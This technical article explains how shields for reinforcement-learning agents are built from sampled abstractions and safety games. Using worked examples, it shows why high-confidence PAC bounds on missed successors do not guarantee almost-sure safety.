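# Why high-confidence sampled abstractions do not make shielded agents almost surely safe

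## Shields, safety games and abstractions built from samples

A shield is a filter between an agent and the system the agent controls. It lets through only the actions permitted by a table computed in advance. The agent can be almost anything, such as a hand-written controller or a neural network that is still in training and tries actions at random, and nobody needs to understand how it works. The safety of the agent and shield together depends on the table, which is computed from a model of how the system responds to each action.

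An engineer can derive that model from the system's equations so that it provably covers everything the system can do, but this is slow, and for many systems nobody knows how to do it. The engineer can instead run a simulator from a selection of starting states and record the results in a table. A shield built from these runs may carry a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the runs left out very little of the system's behavior. Because of how the table is built, this guarantee does not imply that an agent under the shield will never do anything unsafe, or even that the probability of its doing so is zero.

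### Shields for learning agents

Bloem and colleagues first proposed shields for reactive systems, which are programs and circuits that respond continually to inputs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, often cited as 2018, when it appeared at the AAAI conference), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Trial and error makes safety difficult because the agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and it learns from a penalty for a harmful action only after the harm has occurred.

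A shield can sit before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices and leaves safe ones alone. Later papers call these arrangements pre-shielding and post-shielding. In both, the shield should interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could endanger safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve were opened at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the level to 100 before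 the valve could be closed. A useful table therefore has to rule out actions well before any damage occurs, and solving a game shows how early.

### The safety game

A water level, or a vehicle's position and speed, varies continuously, so there are infinitely many states and no table can list them all. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid instead. Its running example is a bouncing ball, whose state consists of its height and velocity. At the start of each control period of 0.1 seconds, the agent either hits the ball or leaves it alone, and the system then evolves until the next choice. A hit works only if the ball is at least four metres up, and each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. The agent has failed once the ball lies almost still on the ground.

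The grid divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells. A cell C′ is a successor of cell C under action a if the system can be in C′ one period after the agent takes action a from some state in C. Post(C, a) is the set of all these successors. It usually contains several cells, partly because the next state depends on where in C the system starts, and partly because the system may behave randomly.

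A safety game ignores probabilities and treats the situation as a game for two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any one of the possible successor states. The agent loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating forces such as wind and gravity as a player is only a way to assume the worst outcome at every step, however unlikely it is. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this view may be overly conservative. However, it gives a guarantee that involves no probability.

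To solve the game, start with the cells that contain no unsafe state and keep deleting:

W₀ = { C : every state in C is safe }

Wᵢ₊₁ = { C ∈ Wᵢ : there is an action a with Post(C, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Each round deletes the cells from which no action is certain to stay inside the remaining set. Those deletions may strand further cells, so another round follows. Since there are finitely many cells, and every round before the last deletes at least one, the process must stop. The set W at which it stops is the winning region: the cells from which some strategy keeps the finite model safe forever. The shield's table then follows directly. For each cell C in W,

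Permit(C) = { a : Post(C, a) ⊆ W }.

Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone flying beside a building in wind. From one cell near the wall, the drone can go north or east, and either way a gust can push it into the building. The first round therefore deletes that cell, even though it contains no building. The second round deletes the cells from which the wind can force the drone into the cells just deleted, and the rounds continue until every remaining cell has an action that avoids the deleted cells whatever the wind does.

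Brorholt and colleagues prove that safety in this game carries over to the real ball or drone if the successor sets include every cell that the system can reach. Under this condition, no run of the real system is unsafe if the agent looks up its current cell and takes only actions that a safe strategy of the game allows there. A finite model that meets the condition is called a sound abstraction, even if its successor sets also include cells that the system can never reach.

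Too many spurious successors make a shield overly restrictive or leave no shield at all. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that a sound abstraction gives only a sufficient condition, so the real system may still have a safe controller even if the game has no solution. A missing successor makes the shield permit something it should forbid.

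Alshiekh and colleagues make the same demand and build it into the game. If the environment ever behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes, the play counts as a win for the agent's side. They reason that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. This is a sensible way to set up the computation, but the correctness proof guarantees nothing once the real system does something that the abstraction excludes.

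### Filling in the successors by simulation

Everything so far assumes that Post(C, a) is known, but finding it is the hard part. Computing it exactly requires knowing where the system can end up after one period from any of the infinitely many states in C. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues can write this problem as a formula about real numbers. An algorithm can decide such formulas, but its running time may grow doubly exponentially. If the dynamics involve, for example, trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance.

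Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, and reachability is undecidable even for some simple ones. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proved this for timed automata with a single stopwatch. A timed automaton is a finite machine with clocks that all run at the same speed, and a stopwatch is a clock that the machine can pause. Such a system is much simpler than a power converter or a car.

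Software can instead compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain all the successors but may contain other states too. Brorholt and colleagues tried this on the ball with a tool called JuliaReach. It took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for a simulation-based shield on the same grid. When they doubled the tool's internal time step to reduce computation, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classed the ball's starting state as unsafe. The ball, whose dynamics between bounces are linear, is a comparatively easy case for such tools.

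Sometimes there are no equations to work from. *DARSY* (2026), which presents a tool for building finite models from sampled transitions, mentions systems that are accessible only through a simulator or experimental data.

So people sample. The procedure of Brorholt and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Choose points in a cell C. They space n points evenly along each dimension, which gives nᵏ points in a cell of k dimensions.
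2. For each action, run the simulator from each point for one control period.
3. Record the cell in which each run ends. The recorded cells form the set Post′(C, a).
4. Do this for every cell, then solve the safety game with Post′ in place of Post.

They call this the "barbaric method", a term they credit to Oded Maler. The finer of their two grids for the ball has 3.6 million cells, so simulating two actions from 16 points in each cell takes about 115 million runs. Each run is short, though, and the simulator works whether or not the dynamics are linear.

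When a system behaves randomly, two runs from the same point may end in different cells. To handle this, Brorholt and colleagues sample the random quantity as an extra dimension or use its worst value, which for the ball is the bounce that loses the most speed. Both options require someone to go through each model by hand. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *Uppaal Coshy*, but found randomness hard to detect in arbitrary models. Their tool lets the simulator draw at random and repeats each run a user-set number of times, 20 in their high-variance examples. They acknowledge that this may miss some corner-case behaviour.

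Other methods also pick the starting points at random, which makes a statistical guarantee possible. Roughly, with confidence 1−δ, a fresh sample has a probability of at most ε of ending in an unrecorded cell.

Any choice of points produces a sampled abstraction, which is a finite model whose successors are those seen in simulation. If the simulator is accurate, every recorded successor is real, but the model may leave out other real successors. A miss is a step in which the system moves to one of these omitted successors.

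On a given grid, sampling can make a shield too lax but never too strict. Let W′ᵢ be the sets that the deletion process produces from the recorded successors, and suppose that Wᵢ ⊆ W′ᵢ, as is the case at the start. If a cell survives the next round of the true game, it has an action whose true successors all lie in Wᵢ. The recorded successors of that action are some of the true ones, so they lie in W′ᵢ, and the cell also survives the next round of the sampled game. By induction, the sampled winning region contains the true one. By the same argument, the sampled table permits every action that the true table permits, and it may permit more.

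One of Brorholt and colleagues' benchmarks, a converter that steps up a direct-current voltage, seems to show the effect. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield. With three or four points, the game was lost from the starting state, presumably because the additional runs found successors that the smaller sample had missed. Brorholt and colleagues write that a strategy computed in this way is "not necessarily safe", and they use tests to justify using one.

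### What "safe" can mean

Claims about shields use the word "safe" in senses that are far apart in strength.

A system is *surely safe* if no possible run reaches an unsafe state, and *almost surely safe* if the probability of ever reaching one is 0. The terms come from game theory. In *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015), a strategy is surely winning if every outcome meets the objective against any opponent, and almost surely winning if the objective holds with probability 1 against any opponent.

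A machine that draws a real number uniformly between 0 and 1 at every step, and fails if it draws exactly 0.5, is almost surely safe but not surely safe. A failing run is possible, but the probability of failure is 0 at each step and stays 0 over infinitely many steps. The example depends on a continuum of outcomes, but sure and almost-sure safety coincide in the finite games of *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026).

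A weaker claim is that the system is *safe with probability at least p up to horizon T*. Here T is a number of control steps, and the claim is that

Pr(x₀, x₁, …, x_T are all safe) ≥ p,

where xₜ is the state after t steps. It takes both numbers to say anything. A system that is safe with probability 0.999 up to step 1,000 may be certain to fail at step 1,001. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking the horizon from the application: the length of a mission, the expected life of a battery, or the time that a safety procedure needs. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, do without a horizon and ask that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stay below a threshold. With the threshold at 0, that is almost-sure safety again.

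Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, which implies safety with probability at least p up to T for any given p and T. Neither converse holds in general.

Heck and colleagues call a shield strongly safe if every policy is safe once it passes through the shield. This is the natural standard, since the point of a shield is that one need not know what the agent will do. A careful agent may well stay safe under a defective shield, or under none, so its safety does not show that the shield works.

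### An example with two cells

A very small system can show how a sampled shield goes wrong. Its state is a single number x. Cell A is the interval [0, 1), cell B is [1, 2), and any x ≥ 2 is unsafe. The system has two actions, "rest" and "run".

| Where the system is | "rest" | "run" |
|---|---|---|
| in A, with x < 0.99 | x stays as it is | x stays in A |
| in A, with x ≥ 0.99 | x stays as it is | x moves to B |
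| in B | x becomes unsafe | x becomes unsafe |

(The example leaves open where in A the state lands after a "run" that stays in A. The game only needs the cell.)

The true successors are Post(A, rest) = {A} and Post(A, run) = {A, B}. Neither cell contains unsafe states, so W₀ = {A, B}. Every action from B leads to an unsafe state, so the first round deletes B. Cell A survives because "rest" stays in A. The second round changes nothing, so the winning region is {A}. "Run" has a successor outside this region, so the table for A permits only "rest". Under this shield, a system that starts in A is surely safe, and x never moves.

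This shield is stricter than it has to be. At x = 0.3 a single "run" does no harm, but the table has only one entry for all of A. If we split A at 0.99, the game permits "run" in [0, 0.99), because "rest" is still available wherever in A the state lands. It forbids "run" only in [0.99, 1). Similarly, on coarser grids Uppaal Coshy produces less permissive shields for the bouncing ball, and sometimes finds no safe action anywhere.

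Suppose an engineer keeps the original two cells and builds the table from ten simulations per action, and all ten starting points in A happen to lie below 0.99. Every "run" ends in A, so the recorded successor set is Post′(A, run) = {A}. The deletion process again removes B and leaves {A} as the winning region. But both actions now appear to stay inside it, so the sampled shield permits "run" in A.

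The winning region computed from the sampled game is correct here. Only the table is wrong, so comparing the two regions would not reveal the error.

Suppose an agent at x = 0.995 chooses "run". The shield allows the action, and the state moves to B, which is a miss. One step later the state is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback such as braking or landing for a system that strays outside its winning region, but no such fallback is available from B. The failure doesn't depend on chance, since from this starting state the agent reaches an unsafe state within two steps with probability 1. An agent that always rests would be surely safe under the same shield, but because of its own policy rather than the shield.

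Better placement of the points would have caught this error. Uppaal Coshy places its outermost point just below the upper edge of the cell, and a run from there ends in B. But this works only because the dangerous strip is at that edge. If the strip were [0.40, 0.41) instead of [0.99, 1), four evenly spaced points at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and just below 1 would all miss it. Hitting a strip of width 0.01 with certainty, wherever it lies, takes about a hundred points along that dimension, or ten thousand per cell and action if there are two dimensions to search. One would also have to know beforehand that the strip is at least that wide, and a record of simulation runs does not contain this information.

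## What the 1−δ and ε in the guarantee refer to

If the engineer in the two-cell example draws starting points uniformly at random from A, each point has a probability of 0.01 of landing in a dangerous strip of width 0.01, whether the strip is [0.40, 0.41) or [0.99, 1). The engineer can therefore calculate the probability that a given number of points all miss the strip, even without knowing where it is. Guarantees for sampled abstractions rest on calculations of this kind. They contain two probabilities, which are easy to confuse with each other or with the probability that the agent is safe.

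### One probability inside another

Fix a cell C, an action a and a probability distribution over the states in C, such as the uniform distribution. The engineer draws n states independently from this distribution and fills in Post′(C, a) by simulation. The missed measure of the pair is

m(C, a) = Pr( a run from a fresh state, drawn from the same distribution, ends outside Post′(C, a) ),

and the guarantee is

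Pr( m(C, a) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The guarantee involves two probabilities because the missed measure m(C, a) is itself a probability. In its definition, the n samples are already in the table and only the fresh state is random. The guarantee instead treats the n samples as random, since other samples could have produced a different table with a different missed measure. The engineer has at least a 1−δ chance of drawing samples for which the missed measure is at most ε. Learning theorists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

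In the two-cell example, m(A, run) depends on whether any sample lands in the strip. If one does, the engineer records both A and B, and the missed measure is 0. (This ignores the case where every sample lands in the strip, which practically never happens with more than a few samples.) If none does, the engineer records only A, and the missed measure is 0.01. For an ε just below 0.01, the bound m(A, run) ≤ ε therefore holds if a sample lands in the strip and fails if none does.

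### How many samples find one successor

Suppose a successor has measure ε, meaning that a run from a randomly drawn state ends in it with probability ε. One run avoids it with probability 1−ε, and n independent runs all avoid it with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. Since 1−ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most e^(−εn), which is no greater than δ once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives 461 samples. Solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01 directly gives 459, so 459 uniform samples from A hit B with probability at least 99 per cent. Ten samples would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

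Raising the confidence level 1−δ takes relatively few extra samples. With ε at 0.01, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of samples from 459 to 1,375. Lowering ε takes many more, because the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε. With δ still at 0.01, finding a successor of measure 0.001 takes 4,603 samples. A guarantee can therefore have a very high confidence level but a fairly loose ε.

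The calculation does not rule out missing a successor with smaller measure. If the dangerous strip is only [0.999, 1), B has measure 0.001, and 459 samples miss it with a probability of 63 per cent. When they do, the table permits "run" everywhere in A. The shield is then faulty, but the bound still holds because the missed measure of 0.001 is well below 0.01. The samples cannot show whether an unseen successor is impossible or merely rare. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about sampled transitions in general.

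The measure of missed successors can also add up. Suppose an action has 100 successors of measure 0.001 each, along with some common ones. After 459 samples, about 63 of the 100 are still missing on average, with a total measure of about 0.063. Finding any given successor of measure 0.01 with high probability is therefore not enough to keep the total missed measure below 0.01, which would require a stronger theorem.

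### A bound on everything missed

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, prove such a theorem. They assume a deterministic system, where the same state and input always lead to the same next state. They don't need its equations, only the ability to evaluate the next state from any state they choose. They divide the state space into n_x cells and choose n_u inputs, which are the actions here. For each cell they pick a distribution that gives positive weight to every state in the cell and none outside it. They write μ for the bound on the missed measure and ε for the coarseness of the grid, but in the notation used so far, their result is as follows.

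Draw n ≥ (1/ε) · ( n_x ln 2 + ln(n_x n_u / δ) ) independent samples for each pair. Then, for every cell C and every action a,

Pr over the n samples( m(C, a) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ/(n_x n_u).

The quantifier "for every cell and every action" is outside both probabilities. This form of the result has no "for every state", because the inner probability is taken over a randomly drawn state.

The proof extends the argument for one successor. If a fresh run misses a given set of cells with probability greater than ε, all n samples land in that set with probability at most e^(−εn). The recorded set could be any of 2^(n_x) sets of cells and isn't known beforehand, so the proof sums this bound over all of them. The probability of recording a set that a fresh run misses with probability greater than ε is therefore at most 2^(n_x) · e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ/(n_x n_u) and taking logarithms gives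 the sample size.

Devonport and colleagues quote the underlying learning bound in too strong a form. Their version also covers sets that leave out some of the samples, and this sample size is too small for those sets. The error doesn't affect the result here, because the recorded set contains every sample by construction. The counting argument also works if each run draws its own independent noise, in which case ε becomes an average over the noise as well as the starting state.

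Devonport and colleagues' numerical example is a ship that has to reach a dock while avoiding two obstacles. The model divides the ship's positions and headings into 3,375 cells and allows 64 inputs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 23,655 samples per cell-input pair, or about 5.1 billion for all 216,000 pairs. Building the model took 18 hours. The researchers call the failure of any pair to reach 90 per cent accuracy a "one in a million" event. The guarantee would still hold if, for every cell and input, a tenth of the cell led to successors missing from the model.

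Most of those samples are needed because we don't know where the ship can go. In the formula's bracket, n_x ln 2 contributes about 2,339 and the confidence term only 26. Devonport and colleagues note that knowing more about the system could considerably reduce the number of samples. For instance, if a speed limit ruled out all but 100 successor cells for each pair, 955 samples per pair would be enough.

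### From one pair to the whole table

A shield depends on many pairs, and a bound for one of them is of little use if others may fail. With N pairs, the remedy is to build each entry with a failure probability of δ/N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the N bounds fails is at most N · δ/N = δ. This holds even if the failures are not independent. For the theorem above, N = n_x n_u, and the guarantee for the whole table becomes

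Pr over all samples( m(C, a) ≤ ε for every C and a ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With two actions, the finer grid for the bouncing ball has 7.2 million pairs. Suppose each pair has one successor of measure 0.01. If δ = 0.01 applies to each pair separately, the table could miss up to 72,000 of these successors on average. Dividing δ by 7.2 million raises the number of samples per pair only from 459 to 2,030, because that number grows logarithmically with the number of pairs.

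The division also protects against an error that solving the game introduces. The solution selects actions that look safe in the table, and an action can look safe because the samples missed a dangerous successor. A bound for one pair chosen in advance would not cover pairs selected afterwards. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build models with upper and lower limits on transition probabilities and divide their allowance for error over all these limits. They point out that a guarantee that holds for the whole model at once also covers a strategy computed from the same data.

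Peper and colleagues avoid the division by drawing states from the whole state space instead of cell by cell. They use the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the probability that the next draw shows a new transition at roughly c₁/n, where c₁ is the number of transitions that turned up exactly once in n draws. They then add a safety margin that shrinks with 1/√n. Their example is a vehicle on a grid of 1,000 cells. Assuming that 12 transitions turned up exactly once in 10,000 samples, they get a missed measure below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

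They conclude that the model contains every transition with a probability of at least 0.1 under uniform sampling. This is vacuously true, because a uniform draw lands in any given cell with probability 0.001, so no single transition can have a probability of 0.1. Taken alone, the computed bound of 0.0935 would allow the model to lack every transition out of 93 cells. Under their formula, it would take at least 850 billion samples to reduce the missed measure to 0.00001, a hundredth of one cell's probability.

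An ε is therefore hard to interpret without its distribution, even within a single cell. If the engineer in the original two-cell example put half the weight on [0.99, 1), B would have measure 0.5 and at least one of ten samples would almost always land in it. But the engineer would have to suspect that strip already to choose this distribution.

Papers also differ in which event the confidence level refers to. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026), it is the event that every combination of cell and input received at least one data point in a prescribed interval. There, ε is the precision of the resulting model, so neither number is the measure of what the sampling missed.

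### Four ways to misread the guarantee

It is a misreading of the guarantee to say that the agent is safe with probability 1−δ. Suppose that, in the example with the narrow strip [0.999, 1) and a table built from 459 samples, an agent starts at x = 0.9995 and chooses "run" whenever the shield allows it. If the samples missed B, which happens in 63 per cent of draws, the agent is certain to fail. Otherwise, the shield blocks "run" and the agent stays where it is. Over the draw of the samples, this agent is therefore safe with a probability of only 37 per cent, although the missed measure is below 0.01 with a confidence far above 99 per cent. The misreading can also understate the agent's safety, because a draw that breaks the bound may leave out only successors inside the winning region, which does not change the actions the table permits.

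It is also wrong to say that the agent is safe with probability 1−ε, because 1−ε refers to a single simulated step from a randomly drawn state, not to an agent's run. Under a table that lacks B, an agent that chooses "run" at x = 0.995 in the original example causes a miss with probability 1, whatever ε is. Agents may also visit the strip more often than uniform sampling would, and they take many steps. Even the bound that Devonport and colleagues derive for a run of T steps, (1−ε)^T, treats every step as a fresh draw from the cell.

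Some guarantees with the same nested form apply to whole runs. *pacSTL* (2025) starts from a computed tube of trajectories that, with high confidence over the samples, contains a new trajectory with probability at least 1−ε. *DARSY* gives a lower bound, also with a confidence level, on the probability that the controlled system meets its specification. The inner probability refers to a run in both cases because the methods are designed to bound that probability. A bound on missed successors cannot be made into a bound on whole runs just by rewording it.

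δ bounds the probability that sampling produces a faulty table, not the fraction of runs in which the shield fails. If 10,000 engineers each drew 459 samples from A in the original example, on average about 99 of them would get no sample in the strip and build a table that permits "run" in A. The other 9,900 or so would build a correct one. The δ of 0.01 refers to the share of faulty tables across many such engineers, but in practice there is usually one engineer with one table.

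If that table is faulty, it stays faulty in every run and on every machine that uses it, because running the agent again doesn't redraw the samples. An agent that keeps heading for the strip will then fail every time, whereas with a correct table it never fails for this reason. *DARSY* likewise describes the outer probability as allowing for the chance of a dataset that leads to an invalid result, and adds that no method based on finitely many samples can avoid that chance.

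Finally, the bound applies to the average over a cell, not to every state in it. Under a table that lacks B, "run" causes a miss with probability 0 at x = 0.5 and with probability 1 at x = 0.995, and the figure of 0.01 is the average over A. In a deterministic system, each state's successor is either in the table or not, so a value strictly between 0 and 1 can only be an average. The formal definition by Devonport and colleagues is easy to misread on this point because it opens with a condition on every state and the cell that contains it. The probability that follows is for a random state from that cell, so it is the same for every state in the cell.

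Some methods do give bounds for every state. Nazeri and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the next state can change when the current state changes. Around each observed next state, they draw a box large enough to hold the next states of all other points in the cell under the same noise. Samari and colleagues also describe methods whose guarantees cover the entire state space, though still only with a certain confidence. These methods can cover unsampled states because of what they assume about the system between the sampled points.

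### Points on a lattice

None of these calculations applies to starting points placed on a lattice. Brorholt and colleagues space their points evenly, and they state in their paper on Uppaal Coshy that the points within a cell are "not drawn at random". Repeating the procedure on a deterministic system therefore gives the same table every time, so there is no random draw of samples for a δ to describe. They claim no ε or δ for the abstraction in either paper.

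For systems with random behavior, Uppaal Coshy's repeated runs support a statistical claim about the lattice points. For example, twenty runs miss an outcome of probability 0.1 about 12 per cent of the time. The runs give no information about the states between the points.

A lattice can still be the better choice. A hundred points at intervals of 0.01 are certain to hit any strip of width 0.01, whereas a hundred random points have a 37 per cent chance of missing it. But the dangerous states might instead be a thousand slivers of width 0.00001 scattered over A, with the same total measure of 0.01. A lattice of a hundred points can miss all of them, while 459 random points still have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Random sampling avoids the assumption a lattice requires about the shape of the dangerous set, because its guarantee depends only on the set's measure.

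An engineer with a lattice table can obtain an ε and a δ by testing the finished table on random points. If the table's missed measure for some pair is greater than ε, the probability that n fresh runs all end in recorded cells is less than (1−ε)ⁿ. Because the test points were not used to build the table, the sample size for one successor is enough to bound the total missed measure. For the ship, 248 test runs per pair without a miss would support the same ε and δ as 23,655 samples used to build the model. If a test run ends in an unrecorded cell, the engineer has to add that cell, test again with new points, and divide δ among the attempts.

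Peper and colleagues apply the same formula to whether a system can remain in one cell indefinitely. They simulate 100 runs from random states in the cell, and all of them leave within ten steps. With 90 per cent confidence, the probability that a new run leaves within ten steps is then at least 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977. (They print 0.79 because they mistakenly took the tenth root.) After such a test, their procedure deletes the transition from the cell to itself, although runs from up to 2.3 per cent of starting states might still remain there.

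### The simulator's successors

Both probabilities concern the system that produced the samples, which is usually a simulator. Suppose the simulator in the original two-cell example contains a small error, so that no simulated "run" ever leaves A and B is not a successor in the simulator. After a million samples, the engineer can correctly claim a missed measure of at most 0.00001 with more than 99.9 per cent confidence, even though "run" still leads from the strip to B in the real system.

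More samples cannot correct this, because they come from the same faulty simulator. Sampling the physical system would remove the simulator's errors, but the guarantee would apply to the system as it behaved during the experiments, and wear or a heavier load could add successors later.

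## Why almost-sure safety depends on every possible successor

Whether an agent can be almost surely safe depends on which successors are possible, not on how probable they are. If safety has no time limit, even a perfect simulator and a tiny missed measure don't guarantee that the shield is safe with probability 1, or with a probability close to 1.

### Why the probabilities drop out

The standard result concerns finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has finitely many states and actions, and for each state s and action a it gives the probability P(t | s, a) that the next state is t. A policy chooses the actions. It may take the whole history into account, and it may choose at random. Now ignore the size of the probabilities and keep only the possible transitions:

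Post(s, a) = { t : P(t | s, a) > 0 }.

These sets define a safety game like the one on the grid, with states in place of cells, and the deletion process gives its winning region W. The result is that, from a given state s,

some policy is safe forever with probability 1 if and only if s ∈ W.

Almost-sure safety depends on every possible successor because a run that violates safety does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*.

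If s is in W, the policy can always take an action whose possible successors all lie in W. If it does so at every step, no run from s leaves W, so no run from s is unsafe.

If s is not in W, the deletion process removes it in some round i, where round 0 removes the unsafe states themselves. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. Then every policy that starts in s reaches an unsafe state within i steps with probability at least pⁱ. For i = 0, s is already unsafe. In a later round, the process removes s because every action in s has a successor that an earlier round removed. Whichever action the policy chooses, the system moves to such a successor with probability at least p. By the same argument, it then reaches an unsafe state within i − 1 more steps with probability at least pⁱ⁻¹, so the product is at least pⁱ.

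In an MDP with N states, i is less than N, so every policy that starts outside W fails with probability at least p^N. For p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this bound is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to matter in practice. But the bound is positive and the same for all policies, so no sequence of policies can bring the probability of failure arbitrarily close to 0. In game theory, a state is limit-surely winning if some policies succeed with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that sure, almost-sure and limit-sure safety are known to coincide in MDPs, as they do in the team games of *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*.

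Some other goals can be met with probability 1 even though a run that fails them is possible. If someone tosses a fair coin until it shows heads, an endless series of tails is possible but has probability 0, because it takes infinitely many tosses. A run that violates safety, however, does so at some finite step.

Lowering a transition probability from 0.5 to one in a trillion therefore never changes the winning region, but lowering it to 0 may. A bound on the missed measure cannot distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from 0.

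### What the samples leave open

The simplest example has one safe state and one action. At every step the system stays in that state with probability 1−η and becomes unsafe with probability η. If η = 0, the system is safe forever. If η is positive, however small, the system survives T steps with probability (1−η)^T, which tends to 0 as T grows, so it eventually fails with probability 1.

The samples support a claim of the form η ≤ ε, and the engineer needs to know whether η = 0.

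Two papers prove that this difficulty makes some learning guarantees impossible. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for safety specifications, no algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy with high probability using a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. This is because a small change in those probabilities can change the answer completely. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) covers specifications written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It shows that learning with such a guarantee is impossible for every specification that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. This rules out the guarantee for "never enter an unsafe state", although an agent can learn to satisfy "stay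 safe for 1,000 steps" with it.

Chatterjee and colleagues' paper is mainly about a decision-maker who faces one of several MDPs, does not know which, and needs a single policy that works in all of them. An engineer with a sampled table is in a similar position, since the real system may have a successor that the samples did not show. Seeing a transition that is possible in only some of the MDPs narrows down which one the decision-maker faces. Chatterjee and colleagues show that, until this happens, an almost surely safe policy has to act as if every transition found in any of the MDPs were possible.

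The two-cell example has two candidate systems, and "run" can lead from A to B in only one of them. A move from A to B would show which system is the real one, but the next step from B is unsafe. The only policy that is almost surely safe in both systems never chooses "run" in A.

### One omission in a chain of cells

A single omission can also corrupt the table far from the cell where it occurs. Suppose a system has only one action, and cell C₁ leads to C₂, C₂ leads to C₃, and so on up to C_k. C_k returns to itself with probability 1−ε and leads to an unsafe state with probability ε.

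In the true game, the first round deletes C_k because its only action may lead to the unsafe state. The second round deletes C_{k−1} because it leads to C_k, and the deletions continue down the chain until round k deletes C₁. The true winning region is therefore empty, which is correct because the system reaches C_k within k−1 steps wherever it starts and is then certain to fail eventually.

Now suppose the samples from C_k miss the unsafe successor. The recorded set is then Post′(C_k) = {C_k}, so the process deletes nothing and all k cells appear to be winning. For k = 1,000, the table contains 1,000 of the 1,001 true successors, but the process wrongly classifies every cell as winning.

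The statistical guarantee still holds because the missed measure, which is ε in the last cell and 0 in all the others, never exceeds ε. For ε = 0.01, its average over the thousand cells is only 0.00001. But a system that starts in C₁ fails with probability 1, after 1,099 steps on average.

The deletions stop spreading once they reach a cell with a safe alternative. Suppose C₅₀₀ has a second action, "wait", which keeps the system in C₅₀₀. The true winning region then consists of C₁ to C₅₀₀, and the true table permits only "wait" in C₅₀₀. The sampled table permits both actions there. An agent that moves on from C₅₀₀ is certain to fail, even though the missing entry is 500 cells away. Every step from C₅₀₀ to C₁₀₀₀ leads to a recorded successor, so an alarm triggered by unrecorded successors would not go off until the system was already unsafe.

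### Misses that do no harm

A miss does not always violate safety. In a variant of the two-cell example, "rest" in B leaves x as it is instead of making it unsafe. B then belongs to the true winning region, because an agent can rest there forever. If the samples again miss B as a successor of "run" in A, the sampled table permits "run" in A, but so does the true table. An agent that runs from x = 0.995 causes a miss and arrives in B, where the shield permits only "rest", so the agent stays safe.

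More generally, if every missed successor lies in the true winning region W, the sampled table permits exactly the same actions in W as the true table. When the true game deletes a cell, each of the cell's actions has a successor that is unsafe or was deleted earlier. That successor lies outside W, so the samples include it. By induction on the rounds, the sampled game also deletes that successor, and therefore the cell. Both games thus have the same winning region. Any action that the true table forbids in W has a successor outside W. The samples include that successor, so the sampled table also forbids the action.

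If an action can lead to ten different cells outside the winning region, the samples need to find only one of them to forbid the action, provided that the sampled game deletes that cell. This helps to explain why a sampled shield may work well even if its successor sets are incomplete. Brorholt and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results: the successor relation connects whole cells rather than single states, so small errors in it often make no difference. For example, if the samples miss a neighbouring cell deep inside the winning region, the table stays the same.

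A violation requires a miss. Suppose a system starts in the sampled winning region and takes only permitted actions. Until a miss occurs, every step leads to a recorded successor in that region, which contains no unsafe state. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability of a miss.

In a finite MDP, almost-sure safety is lost once a miss takes the system out of the true winning region W, because every policy fails with positive probability from any state outside W. A violation does not always follow. The unsafe outcome may have a probability of only 1 per cent from the new state, and the system may return to W.

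### When the smallest probability is known

Sampling can determine which successors exist if the engineer knows a number p_min > 0 such that every possible successor of every cell-action pair has probability at least p_min. A missed measure below p_min must then be 0, because even one missing successor would make it at least p_min. So for any ε smaller than p_min, the guarantee means that the table is complete, with confidence 1−δ.

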